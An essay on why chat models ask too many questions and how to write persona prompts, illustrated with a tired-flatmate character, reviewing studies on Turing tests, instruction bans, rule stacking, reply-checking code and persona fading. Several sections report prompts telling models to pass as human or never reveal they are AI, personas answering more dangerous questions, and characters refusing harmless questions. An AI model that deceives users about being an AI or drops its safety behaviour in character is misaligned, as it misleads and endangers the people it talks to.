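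Each crowdworker talked to one version of the chatbot for six turns and rated the conversation, with more than 100 raters per version. They found the chatbot most engaging when 65.7% of its messages contained a question, and the best listener when 48.9% did. When nearly every message contained a question, only 11.9% of raters said the chatbot asked too many.

The most enjoyable chatbot asked questions more than twice as often as people did in the same task. Tuning a persona by asking users whether they liked the chat may therefore produce a character that asks far more questions than a person would. Similarly, in See and colleagues' overall scores, the best versions came close to people in how engaging they were, but not in how human they seemed.

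The task probably made questions look better than they otherwise would. Participants were told to get to know each other in a few minutes, and See and colleagues warn that people may tolerate less questioning in real social life. Their chatbot was also weak by today's standards and tended to give dull replies such as "I like all kinds of music", so a question may often have been the best reply it could produce.

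### The student who keeps asking

Simulated students also ask too many questions. In the tutoring experiment by Jeong and colleagues, simulated students asked clarifying questions in 75.1% of their messages, about twice the real students' 37.1%. Steering with the user role vector hardly changed the rate, which was 73.6% at the weakest setting, 77.3% at the middle setting and 73.2% at the strongest.

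Steering the model towards the user's role raised the share of its messages that showed a misunderstanding from 3.6% to 18.9%, close to the real students' 21.5%, but did not remove its habit of asking questions. Making a model less like an assistant therefore won't necessarily reduce how often its persona asks questions.

The extra questions may not all come from the assistant default. The prompt told the model to play a confused student, and asking questions is the most obvious way to show confusion, though the real students also showed it by making mistakes they didn't notice. Making the model act more like a user might even add questions, since users ask more than assistants do. In logs of real chatbot use, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, found that people made 15.6 times as many follow-up requests as the models.

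The result also covers only mathematics tutoring, and a model, GPT 5 Mini, did the labelling. It doesn't include a rate for closing questions or offers of help, so we can't use it to estimate how often a simulated flatmate would end a message with either.

### Too few questions and too many

Other researchers argue that chat models ask too little. In the same chat logs, models clarified something in 2% of their turns and users in 6%. The models usually guessed and wrote more. In 45% of turns they gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, such as a story plan followed by an example when the user wanted only the story. People who played the assistant in a comparable set of service conversations did this in 5% of turns.

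Those human assistants also clarified in only 2% of turns, so the models' rate doesn't by itself show that they ask too few questions. Better evidence is that users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with a model, compared with 3% with a human assistant. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the datasets, but at least some of those corrections seem to be cases where the model should have asked a question first.

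Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested how often models ask for clarification, using 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether such a question was ambiguous, most of the ten models recognized the ambiguity in about 60% to 80% of cases. When given only the question, they nearly always answered it. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions, and adding relevant Wikipedia passages lowered the rate further.

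That test used older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. Among newer models, some ask too much and others too little. *LHAW* (2026) gave AI agents long tasks with missing information and let them question a simulated user. In trials where the agent asked at least one question, an LLM judge found needless clarification in 38% of those with GPT-5.2 and too little clarification in 31% of those with Gemini models. The most common fault across all the models was packing several questions into one.

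An assistant can thus ask too few clarifying questions and still end too many replies with a question. A clarifying question is most useful before the answer, but asking it then delays the answer, which a closing question does not do. In one of the sample replies OpenAI published when it introduced GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, the model gave a full answer about how far an arrow would fly under assumed conditions, and only then asked sensible clarifying questions about the distance, the type of bow and whether the scenario was realistic or fictional. It also offered to build a more detailed model.

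Models also differed from people in the small-talk conversations. Ramnauth and colleagues had raters score each message from 0 to 1 on how far it invited the other person to share more. People averaged 0.40 and the models 0.16. On offering help, people scored 0.00 and the models 0.31, although the system prompt had asked for a friendly companion making casual small talk. The models offered too much help and did too little to invite the other person to share, and a prompt that only banned questions would have reduced those invitations further.

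### Where the habit comes from

A common explanation is that chat models learn to ask questions from preference training, in which people or another model choose the better of two replies and the developer adjusts the chat model to make replies like the chosen one more likely. If raters prefer replies that seem interested in the user, this training should make questions more common.

The available measurements suggest that preference training discourages questions. Shaikh and colleagues found a question in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of model-generated preferences. When they trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on these preferences, its rate of follow-up questions in the emotional support chats fell from 20.0% to 16.0%. As training continued, its questions also matched less closely the points where human supporters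 had asked one. This result is from 2023 and covers one small model, and developers' preference data have surely changed since, but it shows that preference training doesn't necessarily make a model ask more questions.

See and colleagues' raters did reward questions, but they judged whole conversations, whereas UltraFeedback compares single replies. Someone who sees only one reply may take a question for a missing answer, while someone who has spent six turns with a chatbot may take it for interest. If so, training for helpfulness over several turns would be a more likely cause. Shaikh and colleagues recommended such training because models trained on single replies had learned to assume too much. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) found that fine-tuning rapidly improved a model's choice between asking and answering in conversations about finance, but this result concerns clarifying questions.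 The idea that multi-turn training taught today's chat models to close with a question is still conjecture.

Chat models may ask few clarifying questions for a simpler reason. According to *When and What to Ask* (2026), benchmarks typically give the model a complete question and grade only the final answer, so the model gains nothing by asking. Su and Cardie similarly blame rewards that favour answers that look useful. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

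Companies also have a commercial motive for chatbots to ask questions, since a question gets another message and companies want people to keep using their products. NextDraft's *All Talk and No Trousers* quotes the journalist Lila Shroff, who asked chatbots for headache tips and got replies that ended with prodding questions. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* collects cruder examples, including an offer to reveal "the one life changing hack you might have missed", and says that their aim is to increase engagement. Press reporting quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* describes an OpenAI memo from October 2025 with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, though this doesn't show that anyone added questions to reach the goal.

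Closing questions may not serve that motive well. The news aggregator Particle.news reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to cut back endings such as "if you want" and "you'll never believe" after widespread complaints, and that some users said they had stopped using ChatGPT because of these endings. Closing questions also appear where a company has good reason to avoid them. OpenAI published a sample reply to show how a safer model would handle a user's growing reliance on the chatbot, and the reply ended by asking what made conversations with it "feel easier or better than talking to people". Platformer objected that this amounted to asking the user for a compliment. The ending could have been a deliberate attempt to prolong use or a habit that nobody noticed in time.

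### A lower rate and a different mix

A prompt can change the rate much more easily than it can put the questions in the right places. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying questions where necessary and follow-ups to continue the conversation, its follow-up rate rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, well past the human supporters' 27.9%. To measure placement they used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

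Here p is the share of messages on which the model and the human supporter agreed (both asked, or neither did), and c is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For follow-up questions, the prompt raised kappa from 0.12 to 0.26, compared with 0.36 between two people. Shaikh and colleagues call the improvement minimal, which seems harsh for follow-ups, since the prompt closed more than half of the gap. Their description is fair for clarifying questions, because kappa stayed at about zero even though the model asked more of them.

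An instruction never to ask anything would presumably go too far. See and colleagues note that people can seem self-centred if they ask too few questions and nosy if they ask too many. A flatmate who answers "how was work?" and never returns the question seems rather cold, which is fine only if the prompt describes a cold character. A persona that can't ask what "gone" means also has to guess, as the assistant does.

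Most personas should therefore ask fewer questions than the model does by default, and a different mix, but few should ask none at all. For the tired flatmate, the first things to remove are offers of help and any question generic enough to follow any message. An occasional follow-up about the shower can stay, and so can "you?" after the other person asks about the flatmate's day. A confused student should ask about half as often as the simulated students did, and more often make mistakes without asking. An interviewer or a counsellor may need to ask as many questions as the model does by default, but one at a time and about what the other person has just said.

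## Writing a system prompt that suppresses questions and other assistant habits

The most thoroughly tested prompt for hiding a model's default assistant behavior comes from a Turing test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each judge chat by text with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, and then choose which was human. If judges choose the machine as the human half the time, they can't tell the two apart.

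In the main experiments, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Each side could send one message at a time, with a limit of 300 characters per message. The software delayed the machine's messages according to their length, which hid its speed.

### The persona prompt

Jones and Bergen wrote two prompts. The plain one told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the human participants' instructions, a description of the interface and some recent news. The persona prompt added a character, a 19-year-old introvert who knows internet culture and writes in slang. Four of the character's traits work against marks of the assistant default:

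- The character doesn't much care about convincing anyone, so they have no reason to be eager or to offer help.
- They know little about most subjects.
- They write very short replies.
- They sometimes ask a question back, but not in every reply.

| System | Judged human with the persona | Judged human without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
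| ELIZA (takes no prompt) | | 23% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. The plain prompt already gave the model a goal and plenty of context, but it didn't describe how to reach the goal. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego press release, Bergen suggests that models can seem human but are less able to work out what that would take. "Sound like a real person" is therefore probably a weak instruction for a flatmate persona, because the model still has to work that out. "You don't know how boilers work" at least specifies what to leave out.

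The judges also gave reasons for their verdicts, and their verdicts were among the most accurate when they cited how a witness handled questions, such as always asking one back, or a witness not knowing something. Constant questions do seem to help judges identify a machine. Some of that accuracy may come from ELIZA, though, which took part in 133 of the games and turns almost anything said to it into a question.

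Jones and Bergen tested the prompt only as a whole, so nobody knows how much each line, including the one about questions, contributed to the result. They had picked it as the best of five prompts in an exploratory study, and they leave open how far the result depends on this particular prompt.

The conversations were also short, with a median of eight messages, or about four from each side. A rule against asking a question in *every* reply has little chance to fail in four replies. A replication with 15-minute games had a median of 22 messages. With the same persona, judges took GPT-5 for human 59% of the time and Llama 56%. This is good evidence that the persona lasts for about eleven replies, but the replication had no plain prompt for comparison. A flatmate persona might also have to last for hundreds of replies, and prompts tend to lose their effect over that many.

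The judges also had no description of the character, so they could tell whether a witness sounded like a person, but not how well it portrayed this particular 19-year-old.

### Forbidding questions

The most obvious line to add to a prompt is a ban, such as "never ask questions". Many people who write prompts believe that bans backfire, and there is some evidence for this. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2,500 prompts that each had one natural answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The model answered each prompt normally and again with an instruction not to use that word. Rana called the word's probability without the ban its semantic pressure, P₀, and found that the chance p of breaking the ban rose with it:

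p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The formula gives about 5% for a word the model would hardly ever have used and 45% for one it would certainly have used. In the data, the model broke the ban in 5% of samples at low pressure and 44% at high pressure.

Banning a word by name raised its probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Quoting "Would you like me to" in a prompt to forbid it may therefore occasionally encourage it, but in most of the failures Rana reports, the ban had too little effect.

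If closing questions behave like the banned words in Rana's test, a ban should be least effective where the habit is strongest, at the end of a helpful answer. But that test was unusually hard, because a model asked to name the capital of France in one word without using "Paris" has no good answer. A model playing a flatmate can end a text in many ways without asking a question.

Tests of banning questions directly are more encouraging. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave three models random sets of 1 to 20 instructions at once, and one of the possible instructions was to use no question marks. As the sets grew, the models followed fewer of their instructions overall, but compliance stayed high for this one and for writing everything in lowercase, which the flatmate also needs. The result comes from single answers, mostly to requests for advice, and it doesn't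 show how often the models would have used a question mark without the rule, so compliance may have been high because they rarely would have.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) offers an explanation for why such bans hold. Mittal gave three models a formatting rule and then added other work, such as arithmetic problems. The models followed rules about avoiding something, such as a forbidden word, at or near 100% of the time. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the reply. In DeepSeek-V3.1, it fell by 50 percentage points for an instruction to finish on an exact phrase. Mittal suggests that a ban applies to every word the model writes, while an instruction about the ending matters only once, hundreds of words after the model read it. Mittal used only six prompts for each kind of rule, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact size of each drop.

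Reasoning before answering can also help a model follow its instructions. *Don't Say It!* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on *Taboo*, a game in which players describe a word without using certain other words. The model kept to the rules 97.4% of the time with reasoning on and 72.2% with it off. Turning reasoning off to get faster replies from a persona may therefore lead to more slips.

The same experiments also tested constrained decoding, in which software prevents the model from producing the forbidden words. This raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from 91.2% to as much as 98.5%, but gpt-oss-20b with reasoning did slightly worse than with a prompt alone. A programmer could block the question mark in the same way, but this wouldn't achieve much because the model could still write "want me to talk you through it" without the mark.

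So a plain ban on question marks will probably work on a current model, at least for a while. But it won't stop the model from making offers phrased as statements, and it will also remove the questions a flatmate should ask.

### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. One of them, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, states that Claude "doesn't always ask questions" and, when it does, "avoids more than one per response". Claude should also try to answer an ambiguous request before asking for clarification, and shouldn't "try to elicit another turn" if the user is ready to leave.

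This instruction limits questions but still allows good ones. In the same prompt, Anthropic also wants Claude to hold an authentic conversation by "asking specific and relevant questions". A model with both instructions has to judge each case, and it can end every reply with one question and still stay within the limit.

The rule has changed little in a year. In autumn 2025, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 to try not to overwhelm the person with more than one question per response, but only in "general conversation". The current wording is shorter and drops that restriction. Anthropic has kept the rule through several generations of models, which suggests that training alone hasn't produced the behaviour it wants, but doesn't show how well the rule works.

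The system prompt for Claude Fable 5 instructed the model not to invite continued conversation or repeat that it was willing to talk. Anthropic dropped those lines for Fable 5.1 (Willison, 2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*).

Anthropic says its updates to these prompts don't apply to its API, so someone building a flatmate persona there has to write their own rule about questions.

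### Rates, replacements, examples and reasons

A ban is only one way to write the instruction. These constructed lines all aim at the same habit:

| Way to instruct | Line for the flatmate | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | "Never ask a question." | Also removes "you?" and "gone as in leaking?" |
| Rate | "Ask a question in about one text out of five." | The model has to keep count |
| Replacement | "End on a complaint, an opinion or a change of subject." | It matters only at the end, when the model may have lost hold of it |
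| Example turns | Five sample texts, one of them with a question | The model may copy what they are about |
| Reason | "You've just done a double shift and want to go to bed." | The model has to infer how a tired person texts |

No published experiment seems to compare all five on a persona, so the case for each is indirect.

A rate, such as "one text in five has a question", is the most accurate description of how people behave, but it is hard for a model to follow. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) found that as other rules are added, compliance falls fastest for rules a model has to keep track of while writing and barely falls for simple yes-or-no rules. A rate is an awkward tracking rule because the model has to look back over its earlier replies. A looser version is probably easier, such as "most of your texts have no question" or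 "if your last text had a question, this one doesn't". The second turns the rate into a yes-or-no rule about a single earlier message, though it still permits a question in every other text.

A replacement gives the model something to do instead of the unwanted habit. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found supporting evidence in programming. Models complied more than 99% of the time with rules that matched their usual way of writing code, but less often with rules that went against it. "Use X" also appeared easier to follow than "do not use Y". Replacing "do not use Y" with explicit steps for the alternative might help further, but this is untested.

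Mittal's result seems to count against replacements, since "end on a complaint" is a rule about the end of the reply. I would not make too much of the conflict: → 

the models in that test had to produce an exact phrase after a long answer, whereas a flatmate's text is about ten words long and nearly any statement will do as an ending. Short replies probably make the replacement easier to follow.

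Example turns show the model several things at once, including length, spelling and how a text ends. They also fit the persona selection account, since each sample line is evidence about who is speaking. Models can copy them very closely. In one example in the Fable 5.1 prompt, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. The sample reply declines to draw Sonic, offers a skateboarding axolotl and ends without a question. A short rationale follows the reply. When Willison made the same request, Claude repeated the sample almost word for word and drew the axolotl, but added a question that began "Want me to".

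That is a single run, but it shows two risks. The model can reproduce an example and still add its usual ending, perhaps because nothing in the example shows that the question was left out on purpose. It can also pick up the example's subject matter, and Willison wondered whether Claude would now think of axolotls slightly more often. If all the sample texts for a flatmate persona are about the boiler, the persona may well bring up the boiler too often.

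Giving the character a reason not to ask questions, such as wanting to go to bed, is the least direct instruction but may suppress the most assistant habits. A ban on questions still allows "let me know if you need anything", which someone who wants to go to bed has no reason to write. The indifferent 19-year-old in the Turing test works on the same principle. However, a model may simply mention that it is tired and keep offering help, so a reason works best alongside a concrete line or two about how the character texts.

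### How many rules a prompt can hold

Someone who finds a slip usually adds another rule, and after a month the prompt has thirty. Vasileva measured what this costs by giving 15 models between 1 and 12 rules at once, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. Software checked every rule. The average chance of following any one rule, when there were k of them, was close to:

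72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each extra rule made the models about 8% less likely to follow each of the others. With eight rules, the models followed any given rule about 41% of the time but followed all eight just 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, had less than a 50% chance of following every rule once there were seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% with three or fewer.

Anand and Chattaraj found a similar decline. The models they tested followed a single instruction about 96% of the time. With twenty instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. Some of the decline was unavoidable because the random sets could include contradictory instructions, such as "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words". But about 12% of the instruction pairs that could be satisfied together also failed more often than expected.

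A model would probably follow a persona's rules better than these numbers suggest. The rules in both tests were arbitrary and unrelated, whereas lowercase, brevity and ignorance of boilers all fit one tired character. Performance also depends on the kind of rule. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with 10 to 500 rules, each requiring a certain keyword, in which the strongest models' performance held steady up to a point and then declined more sharply. Still, a prompt writer has good reason to merge overlapping rules and delete those with no visible effect.

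Moving the question rule to the top or bottom of the list is easy to try, but neither place is reliably better. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that most models followed the first rules in a list best, but that Claude and Gemini models did better with later ones. Vasileva shuffled the order and found almost no relation between a rule's position and how well it was followed.

Rewriting a prompt's rules as a checklist can make a weaker model follow them more often. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn each set of instructions into a numbered checklist that merged overlapping rules and noted which rule takes priority in a conflict. Across sets of 8 to 20 instructions, this raised compliance by 11.0 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made no clear difference for Sonnet. Sorting the rules by category without rewriting them hardly helped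 the two weaker models, and at 20 instructions it lowered Sonnet's compliance from 62.7% to 50.1%. Whether a ban works may therefore depend on how the prompt lays it out, especially on a small model. The checklists were compared with a raw list of rules, so a carefully written prompt would gain less.

### An example prompt

This constructed prompt for the tired flatmate combines a reason, a replacement, a loose rate and examples:

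| Text of the prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| You're Callum, 26, a line cook. The person texting you shares your flat. | Sets the relationship, which leaves little need for a stranger's questions. |
| You got in twenty minutes ago from a double shift. You like your flatmate, but you want to eat and go to bed. | Gives a reason for short texts and few questions, which may also cover habits that no rule mentions. |
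| You know nothing about boilers. The landlord handles repairs and takes days to answer. | Limits Callum's knowledge and gives him something to say in place of advice. |
| You text in lowercase, usually under 12 words. | Leaves no room for an orderly explanation. |
| Once you've replied, stop. End on a fact, a complaint or an opinion. | Replaces the closing question or offer. |
| Most of your texts have no question. You ask if you can't follow what someone means, and now and then you ask "you?" back. | Sets a low rate and says which questions are worth keeping. |
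| Texts that sound like you: "course it has. cold shower then bed i guess" / "grim. you?" / "someone's eaten my pasta" / "nah asleep in ten mins" / "landlord's ignoring me again" | Shows the style. One text in five has a question, and the subjects vary. |

The prompt doesn't list forbidden phrases or mention assistants. Rana's results mildly support this choice. If Callum still offers help, "you never offer to help" is a sensible line to add, since short bans seem to hold well. A version for real users also needs a line on when to drop the character, for example when someone sincerely asks whether they are talking to an AI.

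Nobody has tested this prompt. The only way to find out which lines matter is to remove them one at a time and count how often the unwanted habits appear. Telling a 5% rate of unwanted questions from a 10% rate with reasonable confidence takes over 400 replies from each version of the prompt.

### Checking replies in code

Someone who runs the persona from their own program doesn't have to rely on the prompt alone. The program can inspect each reply before anyone sees it:

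1. Generate a reply and hold it back.
2. Check whether it contains a question or an offer of help.
3. Accept it if it contains neither. Also accept a question, but not an offer, if fewer than two of the last ten accepted replies had one.
4. Otherwise, generate a new reply from the same history and check that.
5. If the second reply fails too, cut its last sentence, provided that this removes the problem and leaves something to send.
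6. Add only the reply that was sent to the history, and update the count.

The third step uses a program, which counts exactly, to enforce the rate that a model has trouble tracking. The sixth step keeps rejected replies from influencing later ones.

Even a small failure rate adds up over a long chat. Suppose that each reply has a 5% chance of containing an unwanted question and that the replies are independent. The chance that a session of 50 replies has none is:

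0.95^50 ≈ 0.08

Only about 8% of sessions would be clean. Now let the program retry once after each failure. If the retry is independent of the first attempt, both fail with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the chance of a clean session becomes:

(1 − 0.0025)^50 ≈ 0.88

One retry would therefore raise the share of clean sessions from 8% to 88%, and the model would generate one extra reply for every twenty. The delay hardly matters, because instant replies from a flatmate would seem suspicious.

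The assumption that the retry fails independently of the first attempt is weak, because both start from the same prompt and history. Whatever led the model to ask a question the first time is still there. Suppose nine messages in ten never lead to an unwanted question, while the tenth, such as "how do i reset it", does so half the time. The average failure rate is still 5%, but every failure comes from the difficult kind of message, so the retry also fails half the time.

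| Chance that the retry also fails | Clean sessions of 50 replies |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 88% |
| 20% | 61% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 80% | 13% |
| 100% | 8% |

Rana's data suggest that a prompt that fails once is more likely to fail again. Failure rates ranged from 5% to 44%, depending on how strongly the prompt favored the forbidden word, and Rana treated the 16 samples from each prompt as dependent when calculating uncertainty. In an equal mix of prompts with those two rates, 24.5% of first attempts would fail, and 40% of the retries after those failures would fail too. Vasileva found that choosing the best of five attempts let models handle only one or two more rules.

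Replies within a session also depend on each other, because one accepted slip makes the next more likely. Failures therefore cluster in some sessions. If the average failure rate is still 5%, more than 8% of sessions will be clean, but the others will contain more failures. A developer should measure how often retries fail in real conversations before relying on the 88% figure.

A retry should depend less on the first attempt if the program changes something in between. It can add a note that the last draft ended with an offer, or make the model's word choice more random. Cutting the last sentence avoids the need for a retry and works particularly well for closing questions, but it fails when the whole reply is a question or the offer is in the middle.

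The detector is the other weak point. The simplest test looks for a question mark, so it misses offers phrased as statements, such as "let me know if you want a hand with it". Retrying can even select for these offers, because they pass the test. The test also misses some of Callum's questions, since someone who texts in lowercase often drops the question mark too, as in "gone as in leaking". And it wrongly flags rhetorical complaints such as "why is it always sunday?"

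A list of common phrases ("want me to", "let me know", "happy to") catches many of the offers and takes almost no compute. An LLM judge can catch more and can distinguish an offer from a fair question about the leak, but it needs labelled examples; GPT-4 scored much better with them. It is reasonable to run the phrase list on every reply and the judge on a sample, and to add to the list any phrases that only the judge caught.

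## How a persona fades over a long conversation

A program that checks each reply for questions and offers won't detect that Callum has started using capital letters or giving sensible opinions on boiler pressure. Such changes can build up over many turns. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) looked for them in conversations of just over 100 rounds, where a round is one user message and one reply.

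### A hundred rounds in character

The study covers seven chat models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the office manager Michael Scott and the computer HAL 9000. The model received a description of the character once, in the system prompt, along with an instruction never to reveal that it was an AI. Each model also had the same conversations without a persona, so the study can show what a fading character turns into.

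Some conversations were interviews about the character, with questions such as where they grew up. Others used requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a four-day itinerary for Lyon. Every model and character got the same messages in two orders, so a run of awkward requests near the end can't explain a decline.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues then cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from before the first round to the end, and added a set of test questions after the text preceding each cut. A model might read 34 rounds of its own conversation as the vampire Lestat and then answer a question from a personality interview. Asking the same question after 0, 34 and 102 rounds isolates the effect of the conversation. An LLM judge also scored the replies within the conversations for knowledge, style and staying in character.

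All three scores fell. When the user made requests, the replies were significantly worse by round 7 than at the start, and they never recovered. In the interviews, the drop became significant only in the final rounds. Each model's longest conversation was between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, well within its context limit.

In the personality interview, the answers moved away from the character's known profile and towards the answers the same model gave without a persona. Answers to questions about the character's life and expertise also got worse, with no significant difference between the two kinds of conversation. Talking about the character seems to slow the fading but not prevent it.

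The wording of the answers changed in the same direction. A pattern-mining program picked out words that set a character's answers apart from the default ones, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston as played by Gemini and "As an AI" for Gemini without a persona. Over the conversation, the character's patterns became rarer and the default patterns more common, which showed that the models were going back to being assistants rather than becoming erratic. By the last round, the program found 41% fewer patterns that separated the two.

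Larger models lost less of the character, but the loss was still significant in the largest ones. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may stay in character longer.

### What a persona costs, and what its fading gives back

Models playing a character were at first worse at following general instructions, such as converting a decimal number to binary, than the same models without a persona. After an interview-style conversation, the gap closed because the model with a persona had become more like the default, which was better at the tasks, not because it had learned to follow instructions while staying in character. Over a long series of requests, quality first rose and then fell, with or without a persona, perhaps because the constant changes of topic were distracting.

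The scoring behind the gap on general tasks is weak. When one of the researchers rated a sample, their choices agreed with the judge's only slightly more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.12). A second test is more reliable because a program checks whether responses meet exact constraints, such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions. Models with a persona met these constraints less often in most rounds, and most of their later scores did not differ significantly from their first.

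To test safety, Luz de Araujo and colleagues mixed dangerous questions with harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a Python script. At the start, the characters answered more of the dangerous questions than the default assistant did, and also refused more of the harmless ones. As the conversations went on, the characters refused more of the dangerous questions and came to resemble the assistant. Keeping a persona from fading may therefore also keep it more willing than the assistant to answer dangerous questions.

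Refusals of harmless questions are harder to explain. They fell after a series of requests but rose after interviews. For example, Gemma 3 27B was asked, while playing the witch Mary Sibley, how to stage a massacre for a TV show. At the start, it talked about the lingering smell of blood. After 102 interview rounds, it refused, "even for a fictional TV show". The default assistant refused fewer harmless questions than the characters did, so this rise doesn't look like a simple return to the default.

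### Characters that did not fade

A newer study found hardly any fading. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned 40 unpublished or very recent stories into simulations. They stopped each story somewhat past its midpoint, had a model write a detailed description of each main character, and let one of six current models play the whole cast from there, with nobody directing the plot. At five points, each character answered questions about their knowledge, relationships and traits in a separate copy of the conversation, so the interview couldn't influence the story.

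A judge graded the answers from 0 to 100. The averages were between 87 and 96, and the median slope over the story was zero for all six models, so the typical character's score didn't fall. But between 17% and 34% of characters, depending on the model, failed the study's test for whether the persona was present. Passing required high scores at four of the five points and no knowledge that belonged to someone else.

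The two studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Just over 100 rounds | Median of 18 rounds |
| Other party | A fixed list of questions or requests | Other characters |
| Description of the persona | Once, at the top | In every prompt, after the history |
| What lowers the score | Less resemblance to the character | Contradicting the description |
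| Models | 2025 or earlier | 2026 |

The kind of dialogue probably explains some of the difference, because people in a story rarely ask a character for unrelated help, such as a recipe. But it can't explain all of it, because the interviews in the 100-round study were also entirely about the character, and answers about the character's life still got worse.

How the model receives the persona seems to matter more. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the program builds a new prompt for every action, with the record of events first and the full description of the character below it, so the description is always close to where the model starts writing. When the researchers removed the descriptions and ran GPT-5.5 on the story alone, its score for traits fell by 13 points between the first interview and the last, so the story evidently wasn't enough to keep a character consistent. But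 this compares a description in every prompt with no description at all, so it doesn't show how well a single description at the top would have worked.

Length may matter just as much. Judging from their logs, the simulations used prompts that averaged about 4,500 tokens, including the prompts for the models that ran the world, whereas the long conversations reached at least 60,000. Eighteen rounds of a story may be too few for a persona to fade much, although in the other study the requests had already done damage by round 7.

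The scoring also favours stability. The judge took points off for contradictions, for speaking as an AI and for missing or forbidden knowledge, so a character who had faded into bland politeness could score as high as 100 by contradicting nothing. The scores do reflect some fading, as the 13-point fall shows, but they are probably less sensitive to it than a comparison with the default would be.

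#### Stable, but partly the model

Zhang and colleagues also compared the character's action at 3,846 decisions with what the same model did when they removed the persona for that one step. They sorted the actions by force, from giving way to crossing a line. Among characters who passed the presence test, the action the model took without the persona was one the persona allowed about three times in four. The persona visibly changed the outcome in fewer than one decision in five.

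When the model's default choice differed from the character's, the default was more often too cautious than too bold. Lady Isolde, for example, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. Claude Sonnet 5, playing her, affirmed this in every interview and scored 100 for traits, but when a decision called for force, it backed off just as it did without the persona. How well a character described themselves hardly predicted how much the persona changed the model's choices.

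Only seven of the 240 simulated stories ended with a goal achieved, while 39 of the 40 human writers resolved the central tension. The simulated characters kept their goals but waited instead of pursuing them. A zero slope therefore means that the mixture of persona and default model behavior stayed the same. A flatmate character who was a little too reasonable throughout would also produce a zero slope.

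Neither study varied one factor at a time, so the disagreement is unresolved. The repeated description and the shorter text seem the most likely reasons for the difference, and the scoring seems to have added to it.

### Attention decay

The best-known explanation for fading is attention decay, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed as a cause of drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. A model draws on earlier text through its attention heads. Whenever the model produces a token, each head gives every earlier token a weight, and the head's weights add up to 1. As a conversation grows, more tokens share that total, so less may be left for the system prompt.

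#### The self-chat test

The researchers had two copies of the same model talk to each other under different system prompts. For example, one copy might be told to be very joyful and the other to reply only in French. After eight rounds, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?" and had the model answer it. A short program then scored the answer between 0 and 1, so no judge model was necessary. For the French prompt, the score was how likely the answer was to be in French. The 100 system prompts covered languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember.

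In a test of 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its prompt as each conversation went on. GPT-3.5 followed its prompt more consistently, but its score still dropped by 10%. Llama 2 also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it had not been given and could only pick up from the partner's messages.

#### The prompt's share of attention

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues added up the attention on the system prompt in the smaller Llama 2 7B:

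π(t) = α(t,1) + α(t,2) + … + α(t,s)

Here α(t,i) is the weight on token i when the text is t tokens long, and s is the length of the system prompt. If a head spread its attention evenly, π would equal s/t. A 100-token prompt would get 10% of the attention at token 1,000 and 5% at token 2,000. This decline would be smooth and would not depend on who was speaking.

The measured share instead stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies. The published curves come from a single attention head in 12 conversations, so other heads may show a different pattern.

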